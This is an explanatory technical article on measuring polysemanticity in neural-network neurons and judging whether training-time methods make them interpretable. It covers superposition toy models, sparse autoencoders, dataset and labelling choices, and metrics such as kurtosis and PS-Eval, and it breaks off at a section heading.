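# Measuring polysemanticity in neurons and judging whether training has made a network interpretable

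## What a polysemantic neuron is, and how training can try to prevent one

A polysemantic neuron is a unit of an artificial neural network that responds to several unrelated things. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an example from the image classifier ResNet50, where neuron 1929 is highly active on pictures of lipstick and on pictures of wild boars. Such neurons hinder mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to translate a network's inner computations into algorithms a person can follow. If every neuron stood for one thing, a researcher could label the neurons and read the algorithm off their connections. But high activity in neuron 1929 doesn't show whether the picture contains lipstick or a wild boar.

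*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the idea of a polysemantic neuron to a 1981 paper by Geoffrey Hinton. Neuroscientists study a closely related property in brains, called mixed selectivity. Most researchers deal with the problem after training, by analysing the finished network. Others change the training in the hope that the neurons will be easier to interpret from the start. Their success has to be judged by measurements that are themselves uncertain.

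### Neurons, activations and features

A layer of a network computes weighted sums of its inputs and passes each sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron is one coordinate of the layer's output after this function. In an image network, a neuron is one channel, which applies the same pattern detector at every position in the image. A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a given input.

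It matters that the coordinate is read after the nonlinearity. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) explains that one can scramble the coordinates of a purely linear representation, undo the scrambling in the next layer's weights, and get an identical model. No coordinate is special in such a representation, so it makes little sense to ask what one of them means. A nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately, which makes training somewhat more likely to align features with neurons but does not guarantee it.

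A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, whether or not a single neuron represents it. Examples include a curve in an image or the opening of a quotation. The word has been hard to define exactly. Elhage and colleagues considered calling any function of the input a feature, but that would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". They also considered counting only properties that people understand, which would exclude any that nobody understands yet. They settled loosely on properties that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to, and conceded that this definition is slightly circular.

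A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one coherent feature. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes a "quote detector" in a small language model trained on Python code. It is positive on tokens (the chunks of text a language model reads) that open a string with either a single or a double quotation mark. Two different tokens activate it, but one description covers both. By contrast, *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) describes a neuron active for both "lender" and "riverside", which would usually be called polysemantic.

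### Superposition

The best-known explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A feature's direction is the pattern of activations it adds to the layer. Features with perpendicular directions can be read separately, but a layer of *m* neurons has room for only *m* perpendicular directions. Any further feature must overlap with others, so a reading of one feature also picks up some of another, which is called interference.

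Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in networks small enough to inspect completely. The input *x* is a list of *n* artificial features, each of which is zero with probability *S* and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to *m* numbers, *h = Wx*, and tries to rebuild it as *x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)*. Training minimises the squared error, with more weight on the features the experimenters labelled important. With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stores depends on how often they occur. When they are always present, it stores the two most important and drops the rest. When each is absent 80% of the time, it stores four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stores all five as a pentagon. Without the final ReLU, the network never benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions.

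Three features in two dimensions are enough to show why, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through this case. The features' directions, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), are 120 degrees apart. Reading a feature means multiplying each hidden number by the matching number in the feature's direction, adding the products, and applying ReLU.

| Features present, each at strength 1 | Hidden numbers | Readings before ReLU | Readings after ReLU |
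|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Second | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Third | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is present, the interference is negative and ReLU removes it, so the reading is exact. When two are present, each comes out at half strength. When all three are present, they cancel, and no decoder could distinguish that input from one with no features. How well the scheme works therefore depends on how often features occur together. If each is present half the time, independently, half of all inputs contain two or more features and come out wrong. If each is present one time in a hundred, this happens on about 3 inputs in 10,000, so when features are rare, representing a third one is well worth the added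 errors.

The hidden numbers in this example can be negative, so they are not neurons in the sense given above. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with a ReLU on the hidden layer, using ten features and five neurons. When each feature was present at least half the time, all five neurons were monosemantic. When each was present roughly 20% to 50% of the time, the three most important features each had their own neuron, and the next three shared the remaining two in a kind of binary code. One feature activated both neurons, another only the first, and the third only the second. Each of these two neurons was therefore active for two features, but the pair identified which of the three was present. At 5% to 8%, every neuron was polysemantic.

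In another toy model, which had to compute absolute values, many neurons responded mainly to one feature and, through smaller weights, to a few others. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activate such a neuron most strongly would mistake it for a monosemantic one. The experimenters say it is very unclear how much of all this carries over to full-sized networks.

### Causes that need no shortage of neurons

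Even when there are few enough features for their directions to be perpendicular, those directions may not line up with the neurons. Suppose two features have one neuron each, and both feature directions are then rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular. As Shi and colleagues note, rotating the coordinates back recovers the original arrangement without loss. They therefore define superposition by the overlap between feature directions, not by how individual neurons respond.

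A neuron can also become polysemantic by chance. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) calls this incidental polysemanticity. Before training, the weights are random, so some neuron will happen to correlate slightly better with a given feature than the others do. Training amplifies that lead, and if there is also some pressure to keep few neurons active, that neuron ends up as the only one representing the feature. If the same neuron starts with the lead for both dogs and aeroplanes, it may end up representing both, even when many other neurons are unused.

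*Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report on the same work, estimates how often this happens. With *n* features and *m* neurons, there are about *n*²/2 pairs of features, and each pair shares a leading neuron with probability 1/*m*, which gives about *n*²/(2*m*) collisions. Half of these collisions persist because the two features have weights of opposite sign, so the output ReLU can separate them and nothing pushes them off the shared neuron. When the signs agree, interference pushes at least one of the features off. That leaves about *n*²/(4*m*) polysemantic neurons. For 256 features, the formula predicts 64 polysemantic neurons out of 256 and 4 out of 4,096, and experiments across that range matched it fairly well.

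The training data in these experiments never contained two features at once, so the network could use one neuron for several features without hurting its performance. A commenter on the report predicted that the effect would shrink greatly, perhaps to zero, if features often occurred together. The researchers replied that unrelated features rarely do, but agreed that the prediction needed testing.

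A remedy for one cause of polysemanticity may not fix another. Adding neurons removes superposition once there are as many neurons as features, but incidental polysemanticity persists until the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features. A thousand features would then need about a million neurons. Rotating the coordinates fixes misaligned features without retraining but does not affect superposition. A penalty on activations eliminates superposition in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, though it raises the error. In the model of Lecomte and colleagues, the same kind of penalty creates the pressure that lets one neuron capture two features. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a real trained network. A remedy that works in a toy model with one known cause may therefore do much less elsewhere.

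### Ways of changing the training

Surveys sort the training-time methods differently. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, group them by design principle, while the essay *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability* separates changes to the architecture from terms added to the training objective. The families that bear most directly on neurons are these:

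- An activation penalty adds the summed size of the activations to the training loss, so that training keeps a neuron active only where this improves the predictions enough.
- TopK gating keeps the *K* largest activations in a layer and sets the others to zero, as Takahashi and Inaba (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, do at chosen layers of a language model.
- A special activation function replaces a smooth nonlinearity, which rarely outputs exactly zero, with one such as ReLU that silences a neuron completely below a threshold.
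- A decorrelation penalty raises the loss when different units rise and fall together, which pushes distinct features towards separate directions.
- Weight sparsity sets all but the largest weights to zero after every training step, so that each neuron connects to only a few others; in the sparsest models of Gao, Rajaram and colleagues about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.
- A mixture of experts divides a layer into blocks and sends each input through only a few of them, so that the network can afford many more neurons for the same amount of computation.

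The word "sparse" can describe features, activations or weights. Sparse features are ones that rarely occur, which makes superposition advantageous. Sparse activations and sparse weights are attempted remedies. Elhage and colleagues argued that superposition exploits neurons that run on every input even though the features they carry are rare, so running fewer neurons, as mixtures of experts do, should remove much of the advantage. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of that prediction, though *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that whole experts are monosemantic enough to take short labels. It does not claim that they are entirely monosemantic.

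The main alternative leaves the model unchanged and fits a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to its activations, usually after the model has been trained. In *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025), the SAE turns a vector of activations *x* into a longer vector *z = TopK(W*<sub>enc</sub>*(x − b))*, which has only *K* nonzero entries, and reconstructs *x* as *W*<sub>dec</sub>*z + b*. Training the SAE minimises the squared difference between *x* and its reconstruction. Researchers then interpret the entries of *z* instead of the neurons, although the reconstruction is only approximate.

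Evaluations also often use ablation and perplexity. To ablate a neuron, researchers replace its activation with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and see what the model loses. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Researchers compare a specially trained model with an ordinary one, called the baseline. If the specially trained model has clearer neurons but higher perplexity, the difference in perplexity is part of the tradeoff.

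### No agreed definition to measure against

The definition at the head of this section depends on the word "unrelated", but there is no accepted procedure for deciding whether two things are unrelated. Gao, Meng and colleagues find no widely accepted metric for interpretability that comes from a model's design. Evaluators instead use proxies such as sparsity, which do not guarantee that a neuron has a clear meaning.

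Working definitions of a polysemantic neuron disagree. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) treats a neuron as polysemantic if it ranks among the 30% most active for more than one class in a dataset. In the language model GPT-2, the two classes of IMDB, a set of positive and negative film reviews, shared more than 60% of their top neurons. That figure may overstate polysemanticity, since a neuron that responded simply to talk of films would rank highly for both classes and count as polysemantic despite having one meaning. *NeuronScope* (2026) instead collects the texts that activate a neuron strongly and treats them as a mixture of *K* groups, each with its own concept, so whether the neuron counts as polysemantic depends on how finely one divides the texts.

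Ait Hou and Hwa suspected that a neuron for "lender" and "riverside" may be responding to the word "bank". In models from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, they compared the same word used with different meanings to different words with the same meaning, and consistently found more overlap when the word was the same. The neuron has two meanings, money and rivers, if we sort by concept, but only one if we sort by word form. Anyone designing a score has to choose a convention for such cases, so every score is a proxy, and training can satisfy a proxy without producing anything a person would find clear. *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability* gives the example of a neuron that fires on exactly one type of token, where the type is arbitrary and has no coherent meaning. Such a neuron is technically monosemantic but doesn't help anyone understand the network.

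## Choosing the inputs and deciding what counts as one meaning

Before computing a score, an evaluator has to choose which unit to examine, which dataset to run through the network, which range of activations to look at, and how finely to distinguish one meaning from another. Any of these choices can change how polysemantic a neuron appears, even though the network stays the same.

### Which unit

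Researchers use the word "neuron" for different things. Ait Hou and Hwa read activations after the nonlinearity in each layer's MLP (the feed-forward part of a language model's layer), at the last token of the tested word. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* uses coordinates of the hidden state, the vector that each layer passes to the next. No nonlinearity acts on those coordinates separately, so a high rate of polysemanticity among them may overstate the rate among MLP neurons.

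In an image network, a neuron has one activation for each patch of a picture, but ranking pictures requires a single number for each picture. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, averaged the activations over all the patches. Averaging favours pictures in which a pattern covers a large area, whereas taking the highest patch activation would favour pictures in which the pattern appears strongly in one place. The choice could therefore change which pictures rank highest for a neuron.

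The unit can also be an SAE feature, but features are a poor guide to the neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) compares the features of an SAE for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. The features were also significantly more specific than the neurons. Comparing one model's neurons with another model's SAE features would therefore mix the effect of training with the effect of changing the unit.

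### Which dataset

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how much a neuron's apparent meaning can depend on the dataset. The researchers ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, an early language model from Google, and looked for the ones that most strongly activated each neuron. For neuron 221, the strongest inputs among questions from the website Quora were about the meanings of various songs. Among Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, they described historical events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

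Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets were random. Both found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons and about as often for random directions (27 of 33), but for only 4 of 29 random sets of sentences. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion to three causes. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest along a direction come from a different part of the space in each collection. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction resemble each other, even if the direction has no meaning. This would explain why random directions looked as meaningful as neurons. Finally, some annotators saw patterns much more readily than others, with one recording 0.56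 patterns per direction and another 1.6.

The units in this study were coordinates of BERT's final output for a marker token at the start of each sentence, so the result may not carry over fully to neurons read after a nonlinearity. Some of the patterns were real, however. The researchers divided the sentences into five bands by activation and counted how often particular tokens appeared in each band. Within a single collection, the count rose or fell steadily across the bands for 23% to 30% of neuron–token pairs, against 1.7% expected by chance. For 1.9% of pairs, this happened in all four collections, which is far more than chance would produce.

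One response is to use a more varied dataset. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) draws its inputs from the Pile, a large mixture of text collections, and reports that every set of strongest inputs it examined came from at least two of those collections. A pattern that holds across collections is better evidence, but a neuron whose highest activations all occur in one kind of text could still be misleading.

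A stronger check is to test the label on a new dataset. Dravid and colleagues did this with two neurons from the same layer of the language model Pythia-6.9B. Both seemed to detect JavaScript, judging by the inputs from the Pile that activated them most. One was a "Rosetta neuron", meaning that its activations closely matched those of a neuron in an independently trained model. The researchers ran both neurons over a collection of functions in six programming languages and selected the functions that activated each one most. They scored each selection by F1, which combines the share of selected functions that were JavaScript with the share of all the JavaScript functions that were selected. The Rosetta neuron scored 0.98 and the other scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 of a random selection. The second neuron responded to web programming more broadly, including PHP. This is only one pair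 of neurons, but it shows that a label based on a neuron's strongest inputs can be badly wrong even when it looks right on the original dataset.

Scores for SAE features also depend on the dataset. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe SAE features and scored the descriptions in four ways, using text from the Pile, C4 (a collection of web pages), Wikipedia and GitHub code. They measured agreement between datasets with the intraclass correlation, which is the variance between features divided by the total variance between and within features. It is 1 if each feature gets the same score on every dataset. Across two models and the four scores, it ranged from 0.02 to 0.41, and the researchers treat anything below 0.5 as poor. This disagreement was hard to see in the averages. For the smaller model, the average of one score stayed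 between 0.655 and 0.688 on all four datasets while the scores of individual features rose and fell.

Some disagreement between datasets is legitimate, since a feature for program code has little to respond to in Wikipedia. But the Pile and C4 are both general web text, and on one of the scores the ten best features on the Pile overlapped with the ten best on C4 less than chance would predict. With about 250 features in the pool, chance predicts an overlap of less than half a feature, so this result only means that there was no reliable overlap. The dataset also determines which features can be scored. For the smaller model, 258 sampled features were active in the Pile sample but only 215 in the Wikipedia sample. A training method that makes neurons activate less often may therefore change the average score simply by changing which neurons are scored.

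### Which activations

Most evaluators look only at the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, which can hide its weaker responses, as in one of Elhage and colleagues' toy models. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* gives an example from the language model Llama-3.2-3B, tested on news articles. Articles near the top of unit 1525's activation range mixed technology with business, such as subscription plans for Wi-Fi. Those near the middle were about computer chips, and those near the bottom included genetically altered "marathon racers" and soldiers voting overseas. Someone who saw only the top articles might have concluded that the unit was about the business side of technology.

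One proposal gives each concept its own range of activations, *μ ± τσ*, where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the unit's activation on inputs with that concept, and *τ* sets the width of the range. This helps only if the ranges are separate. They often were in the units most active for a concept, but they overlapped much more in other units and in early layers, and in some units they overlapped completely. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) reports that a neuron's categories overlap across segments of its activation range instead of occupying separate ones. An evaluator therefore can't assume that one band of activation corresponds to one meaning.

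A simpler precaution is to sample inputs from the whole range of activation strengths. *DECODE* (2026) divides the inputs that activate an SAE feature into four bands by strength and takes five from each. The number of examples also matters. When Dravid and colleagues showed a judge more of the images that activated each neuron most strongly, it classified fewer neurons as monosemantic. Sampling the whole range includes weak activations, which may have little effect on the model's output. Ablation can test whether they do.

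### How fine a concept

Dravid and colleagues discuss a neuron that fires for both cats and dogs. It has one meaning if mammals count as a single concept and two if each species counts separately. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) makes finer distinctions, describing separate vectors for black dogs, brown dogs and bulldogs in a model that handles images and text. Their specificity, roughly how often the images that activate a vector show its assigned concept, was 93%, 76% and 50% respectively. The brown-dog vector sometimes responded to dark-coloured dogs, which is a mistake if the concept is "brown dog" but not if it is "dog". The bulldog vector also responded to toy dogs, so its score depends on whether a toy dog counts as a dog.

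Definitions of a concept leave open how broad a concept can be. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified across contexts, so "cat", "mammal" and "animal fur" all qualify. The definition also allows for concepts that people can't interpret. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) separates polysemantic neurons from "faceted" ones, which respond to several things with a shared meaning, such as knives, forks and spoons. A neuron for dice and poetry would be polysemantic. The neuron for cats and dogs is presumably faceted by this standard, but the paper notes that "shared meaning" is subjective.

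The instructions to the judge often determine how broad a single meaning can be. Dravid and colleagues told their judge to accept any texture, shape, object part or abstract concept as a single feature, even one that is hard to name. Under that rule, a neuron that responds to cats and dogs could easily count as detecting one feature, fur. The researchers use the resulting percentages to compare groups of neurons, which is safer than reading them as the true share of monosemantic neurons.

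An evaluator can catch some labels that are too broad by testing whether new inputs that fit the label activate the unit. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes an SAE feature with an existing label about web development. Texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature at all, but texts about the programming language Dart did. Another feature was labeled as responding to third-person singular verbs, when it actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Similarly, if the neuron for cats and dogs doesn't activate on horses and whales, "mammals" is the wrong label. But the test wouldn't show whether the neuron has two meanings, cats and dogs, or one, household pets.

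*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) grades polysemanticity on a scale, rather than as yes or no, by writing several descriptions for each unit and measuring how much they differ. One unit of GPT-2 XL scored high because its descriptions covered quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and indefinite articles. A unit that responds to cats and dogs would presumably score lower than one that responds to dice and poetry. Researchers still have to decide how broad one meaning can be, but they now do so when they choose how to measure similarity between descriptions.

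### Word form or meaning

In language, an evaluator also has to choose between sorting by word form and sorting by meaning, as with the neuron for "lender" and "riverside". To measure how much each contributes to the overlap between neurons' responses, Ait Hou and Hwa took 407 nouns and verbs from SemCor, a collection of sentences in which people have labelled words with their dictionary senses, and chose two clearly different senses of each. They then compared pairs of sentences in a 2×2 design:

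| | Same meaning | Different meanings |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "Bank" as a lender in both sentences (*O*<sub>both</sub>) | "Bank" as a lender and as a riverside (*O*<sub>word</sub>) |
| **Different words** | A word and its synonym (*O*<sub>meaning</sub>) | Two unrelated words (*O*<sub>neither</sub>) |

Each *O* is the average overlap between the two sets of activations, measured mainly by cosine similarity, which is high when the same neurons are active in the same proportions. The lexical ratio is

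*R* = (*O*<sub>word</sub> − *O*<sub>meaning</sub>) / (*O*<sub>both</sub> − *O*<sub>neither</sub>).

Suppose that sharing a word adds *f* to the overlap, sharing a meaning adds *m*, and sharing both adds *f* + *m*, as the study's checks suggest it nearly does. Then *R* = (*f* − *m*)/(*f* + *m*). A ratio of 0 means that word and meaning contribute equally, 0.5 means that the word contributes three times as much as the meaning, and 1 means that only the word contributes.

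The ratio was positive in all nine models, all from 2023 or earlier. In the largest, LLaMA-2-70B, overlap averaged 0.117 for pairs sharing only a word and 0.076 for pairs sharing only a meaning, giving a ratio of 0.45. The researchers repeated the test on three of the models with Wikipedia sentences for 20 nouns and again found more overlap for a shared word than for a shared meaning.

When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected GPT-2's scores for this effect, they reclassified only 6.5% of the neurons flagged as polysemantic in one middle layer and 10.4% on average across layers. Yet about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated flagged neurons shared a word form. The figures can differ this much because the 57% counts pairs of inputs, while the other two count neurons. Suppose five inputs activate a neuron, four containing "bank" and one containing "violin". Six of the ten possible pairs share a word,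 but the neuron still responds to both "bank" and "violin", so removing the effect of the shared word doesn't make it monosemantic.

The correction was also narrow, because it subtracted *R* times the layer's average polysemanticity score only for the 50 neurons that most reliably detected each word, about 1.6% of the neurons in a GPT-2 layer. The researchers call the result a conservative lower bound. The 57% applies only to a dataset of words with several meanings, and they warn against reading it as a general error rate. Neither number measures the share of supposedly polysemantic neurons in ordinary text that are really word detectors.

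The study also claims that the effect is not simply inherited from the token embeddings, the fixed vectors that stand for each token before the network does any processing. Its stated criterion is that the ratio inside the network should exceed the ratio for the embeddings. The main text gives 0.71 to 0.88 for the embeddings, and 0.74 falling to 0.29 across the layers of GPT-2. The appendix has the figures needed to check:

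| Model | Embeddings | First layer | Next layer listed | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.713 | 0.735 | 0.629 (second) | 0.290 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.720 | 0.751 | 0.700 (second) | 0.270 |
| BERT | 0.778 | 0.662 | 0.566 (second) | 0.209 |
| ELECTRA | 0.727 | 0.686 | 0.528 (second) | 0.250 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.821 | 0.836 | not listed | not listed |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.882 | 0.910 | not listed | not listed |
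| Pythia-12B | 0.891 | 0.913 | 0.516 (sixth) | 0.288 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.815 | 0.911 | 0.406 (sixth) | 0.250 |

Six of the eight models meet the criterion in the first layer, five of them by about 0.03 or less, while BERT and ELECTRA fail. No later layer with a listed value meets it in any model, and GPT-2 fails in eleven of its twelve layers. A simpler account fits the figures at least as well, namely that word identity enters with the embeddings and the network gradually reduces its influence. The claim about where the effect originates is therefore weak, but the warning to evaluators doesn't depend on it, because shared words produce more overlap than shared meanings at every layer.

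The problem extends to SAEs, where Ait Hou and Hwa found that 18% to 36% of the features active for an ambiguous word did not distinguish its senses. Their main example is less convincing. The feature fires on 47.5% of all inputs and for 232 ambiguous words, including "foot", "church" and "kick". They say it encodes word form, but a feature active for so many different words isn't detecting any particular one.

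### Separate senses as the test of a good feature

*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter convention. Its benchmark, PS-Eval, counts a feature that responds to two senses of one word as an error. The benchmark has 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, which has the same meaning in half the pairs and different meanings in the other half. In one pair, "space" means the place where astronauts walk in one sentence and the gap between someone's teeth in the other. For each sentence, the researchers find the SAE feature that activates most strongly on the word. The two sentences should have the same top feature if and only if the word has the same meaning in both.

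Recall is the share of same-meaning pairs that get the same top feature, and specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs that get different ones. It helps to compare the results for publicly available SAEs with what three imaginary SAEs would score:

| SAE | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary: one feature per sense | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Imaginary: one feature per word | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
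| Imaginary: features chosen at random | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Public SAE for GPT-2 small | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Public SAE for Pythia-70M | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Public SAE for Gemma2-2B | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Choosing features at random gives almost perfect specificity, so Minegishi and colleagues advise against using specificity alone. They recommend accuracy or F1 as safer, but an SAE that only detects words, regardless of their meaning, would still have an F1 of 0.67. One of the SAEs they trained, whose activation function has a raised threshold, scored almost exactly as such a word detector would, with a recall of 0.995 and a precision of 0.500 (precision is the share of pairs with the same top feature that also share a meaning). The SAE for GPT-2 small does separate some senses, but its top feature was the same for 62% of the pairs with different meanings. The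 benchmark uses only the top feature, which may reflect something other than the word's meaning, so it would miss a difference in meaning that an SAE represents in its other features.

A neuron that fires for "space" in both senses thus fails PS-Eval, but Ait Hou and Hwa would not count it as evidence of superposition. The better convention depends on the purpose. A researcher estimating how many unrelated features a network has packed together should exclude word detectors, but one who wants to change what a model does with one sense of a word needs units that separate the senses. Depth matters under either convention, because the lexical ratio is lower in later layers and specificity on PS-Eval improves from about the sixth layer of GPT-2 small. Comparing an early layer of one model with a late layer of another could therefore produce a difference unrelated to their training.

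## Scoring a neuron from activation statistics and labelled categories

The easiest scores to compute use only a neuron's outputs or the weights attached to it. Others also use labels that assign each input to a category. Nobody has to read the inputs, so an evaluator can compute both kinds of score for every neuron in a model. But which neurons count as polysemantic often depends on the score.

### How often neurons fire

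A neuron's firing share is the fraction of inputs on which its activation is above zero. An evaluator can also count how many neurons are active on a single input. Both measure sparsity, and the average count per input equals the sum of all the neurons' firing shares.

A neuron's firing share, the fraction of inputs on which it fires, is not enough to tell whether it has one meaning or several. A neuron that detects one rare thing should have a low firing share, but so should one that detects ten unrelated things, each present in 0.1% of inputs, because it fires on only about 1% of inputs. A neuron with a high firing share can also have a single meaning. For example, one that detects lower-case words fires constantly.

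The number of active neurons is even less informative about polysemanticity when the designer fixes it. The sparse layers in Takahashi and Inaba's models keep 64 of 1,024 or 2,048 activations, so the average firing share can't exceed 6.3% or 3.1%. The architecture sets this limit, which would be the same even if every neuron were polysemantic.

### Correlation between neurons

The correlation between neurons *i* and *j* is

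*ρ* = E[(*a*<sub>i</sub> − *μ*<sub>i</sub>)(*a*<sub>j</sub> − *μ*<sub>j</sub>)] / (*σ*<sub>i</sub>*σ*<sub>j</sub>),

where *a* is a neuron's activation, *μ* and *σ* are its mean and standard deviation, and E is the average over inputs. It is 1 if the two activations rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 if they have no linear relation.

Neurons in a layer can have low correlation without having separate meanings. In the earlier example of two features rotated by 45 degrees, one neuron carries (*x* + *y*)/√2 before the nonlinearity and the other carries (*x* − *y*)/√2, where *x* and *y* are the strengths of the features. The covariance of the two neurons is half the difference between the variances of *x* and *y*. If those variances are equal, the correlation is zero even though both neurons respond to both features, so a decorrelation penalty on this pair would be zero.

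Correlation between separately trained models is more useful. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) ran 100 million tokens through each of five copies of GPT2-medium that differed only in their random starting weights. For every neuron in one copy, they found the most correlated neuron in each of the others. They subtracted a null baseline, the best correlation available among random mixtures of neurons. Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5. In GPT2-small, 4.2% did.

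When Gurnee and colleagues inspected these "universal" neurons, most had a clear interpretation, such as a particular word, a comma in the previous position, or places in Japan. A match between models is therefore a good sign that a neuron is interpretable, but it doesn't prove that the neuron has a single meaning, because common inputs dominate the correlation. They also found many near-duplicate neurons within one model. They suggest that these may be polysemantic neurons that share a common feature but each respond to a different set of rarer ones.

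### Kurtosis of activations

Kurtosis measures how much of a distribution's spread comes from rare, extreme values. The excess kurtosis of a neuron's activation is

*K* = E[(*a* − *μ*)⁴] / *σ*⁴ − 3,

and the subtraction makes it zero for a bell curve. The idea is that a monosemantic neuron is silent most of the time and fires strongly when its feature appears. Gurnee and colleagues did find very high kurtosis among universal neurons, measured just before the nonlinearity, while the other neurons were close to a bell curve.

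If a neuron outputs 1 on a fraction *p* of inputs and 0 on the rest, its excess kurtosis is 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) − 6. This is −2 if it fires on half of inputs, 5 if it fires on 10% and 95 if it fires on 1%. The value depends only on *p*, so a neuron that fires on 1% of inputs scores 95 whether those inputs have one topic or ten. *Learning from Emergence* (2023) uses a related quantity, based on how far an activation lies from the neuron's average, to find monosemantic neurons during training and suppress them. This quantity doesn't use labels, so it can't distinguish one rare meaning from several either.

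Kurtosis can also reflect the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) computed kurtosis across the coordinates of the hidden state for one token at a time and found it far above the bell-curve value. They then trained models with fixed random rotations between the hidden state and the layers that read it. These models predicted text just as well, but their hidden states no longer had high kurtosis. The researchers tentatively attributed the high kurtosis to Adam, a standard optimiser that rescales the update to each weight separately.

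The blog post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* compared identical 12-million-parameter models trained with different optimisers. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with plain gradient descent with momentum. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that a modified Adam that computes updates in rotated coordinates also greatly reduces kurtosis. *S2D* (2026) reviews this evidence and describes the extreme magnitudes as mostly artefacts of optimisation. These results concern hidden-state coordinates, so the effect may be smaller for neurons read after a nonlinearity. Still, if a training-time method also changes the optimiser, a change in kurtosis is weak evidence of a change in what the neurons represent.

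### Kurtosis over the vocabulary

Researchers can compute kurtosis from a neuron's weights instead of its activations. When an MLP neuron fires, it adds its output weights, scaled by its activation, to the hidden state. Multiplying those weights by the matrix that turns the final hidden state into token scores gives a number for each token in the vocabulary, showing how much the neuron raises or lowers that token's score. High kurtosis across these numbers means the neuron strongly affects a few tokens and barely affects the rest. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that raises the scores of the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years.

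*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) tested this measure on neurons that earlier researchers had linked to specific concepts. The median concept neuron scored higher than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and higher than 95% in OLMo-7B. The measure also rose sharply early in training, so it reflects something the network learns. But a high score does not guarantee that a neuron represents a specific concept, since one in ten random neurons in Llama-2-7B scored above the concept neurons' median. High scores can also come from "glitch tokens", which the model barely saw in training and whose vectors have extreme lengths. Avrahamy and colleagues exclude known glitch tokens from their calculations.

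Vocabulary kurtosis would also be high for a neuron that promotes five unrelated words, because it doesn't depend on which tokens are affected. The measure can miss neurons with a clear job that doesn't involve particular tokens. In the last layer of GPT2-medium, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron whose effects on token scores vary less than those of any other neuron in the model. It seems to regulate the overall confidence of the model's predictions. Dravid and colleagues used vocabulary kurtosis to show that Rosetta neurons become more selective in larger language models, while the average kurtosis of other neurons stays near zero. They treat the result only as proxy evidence.

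### Scores that use labels

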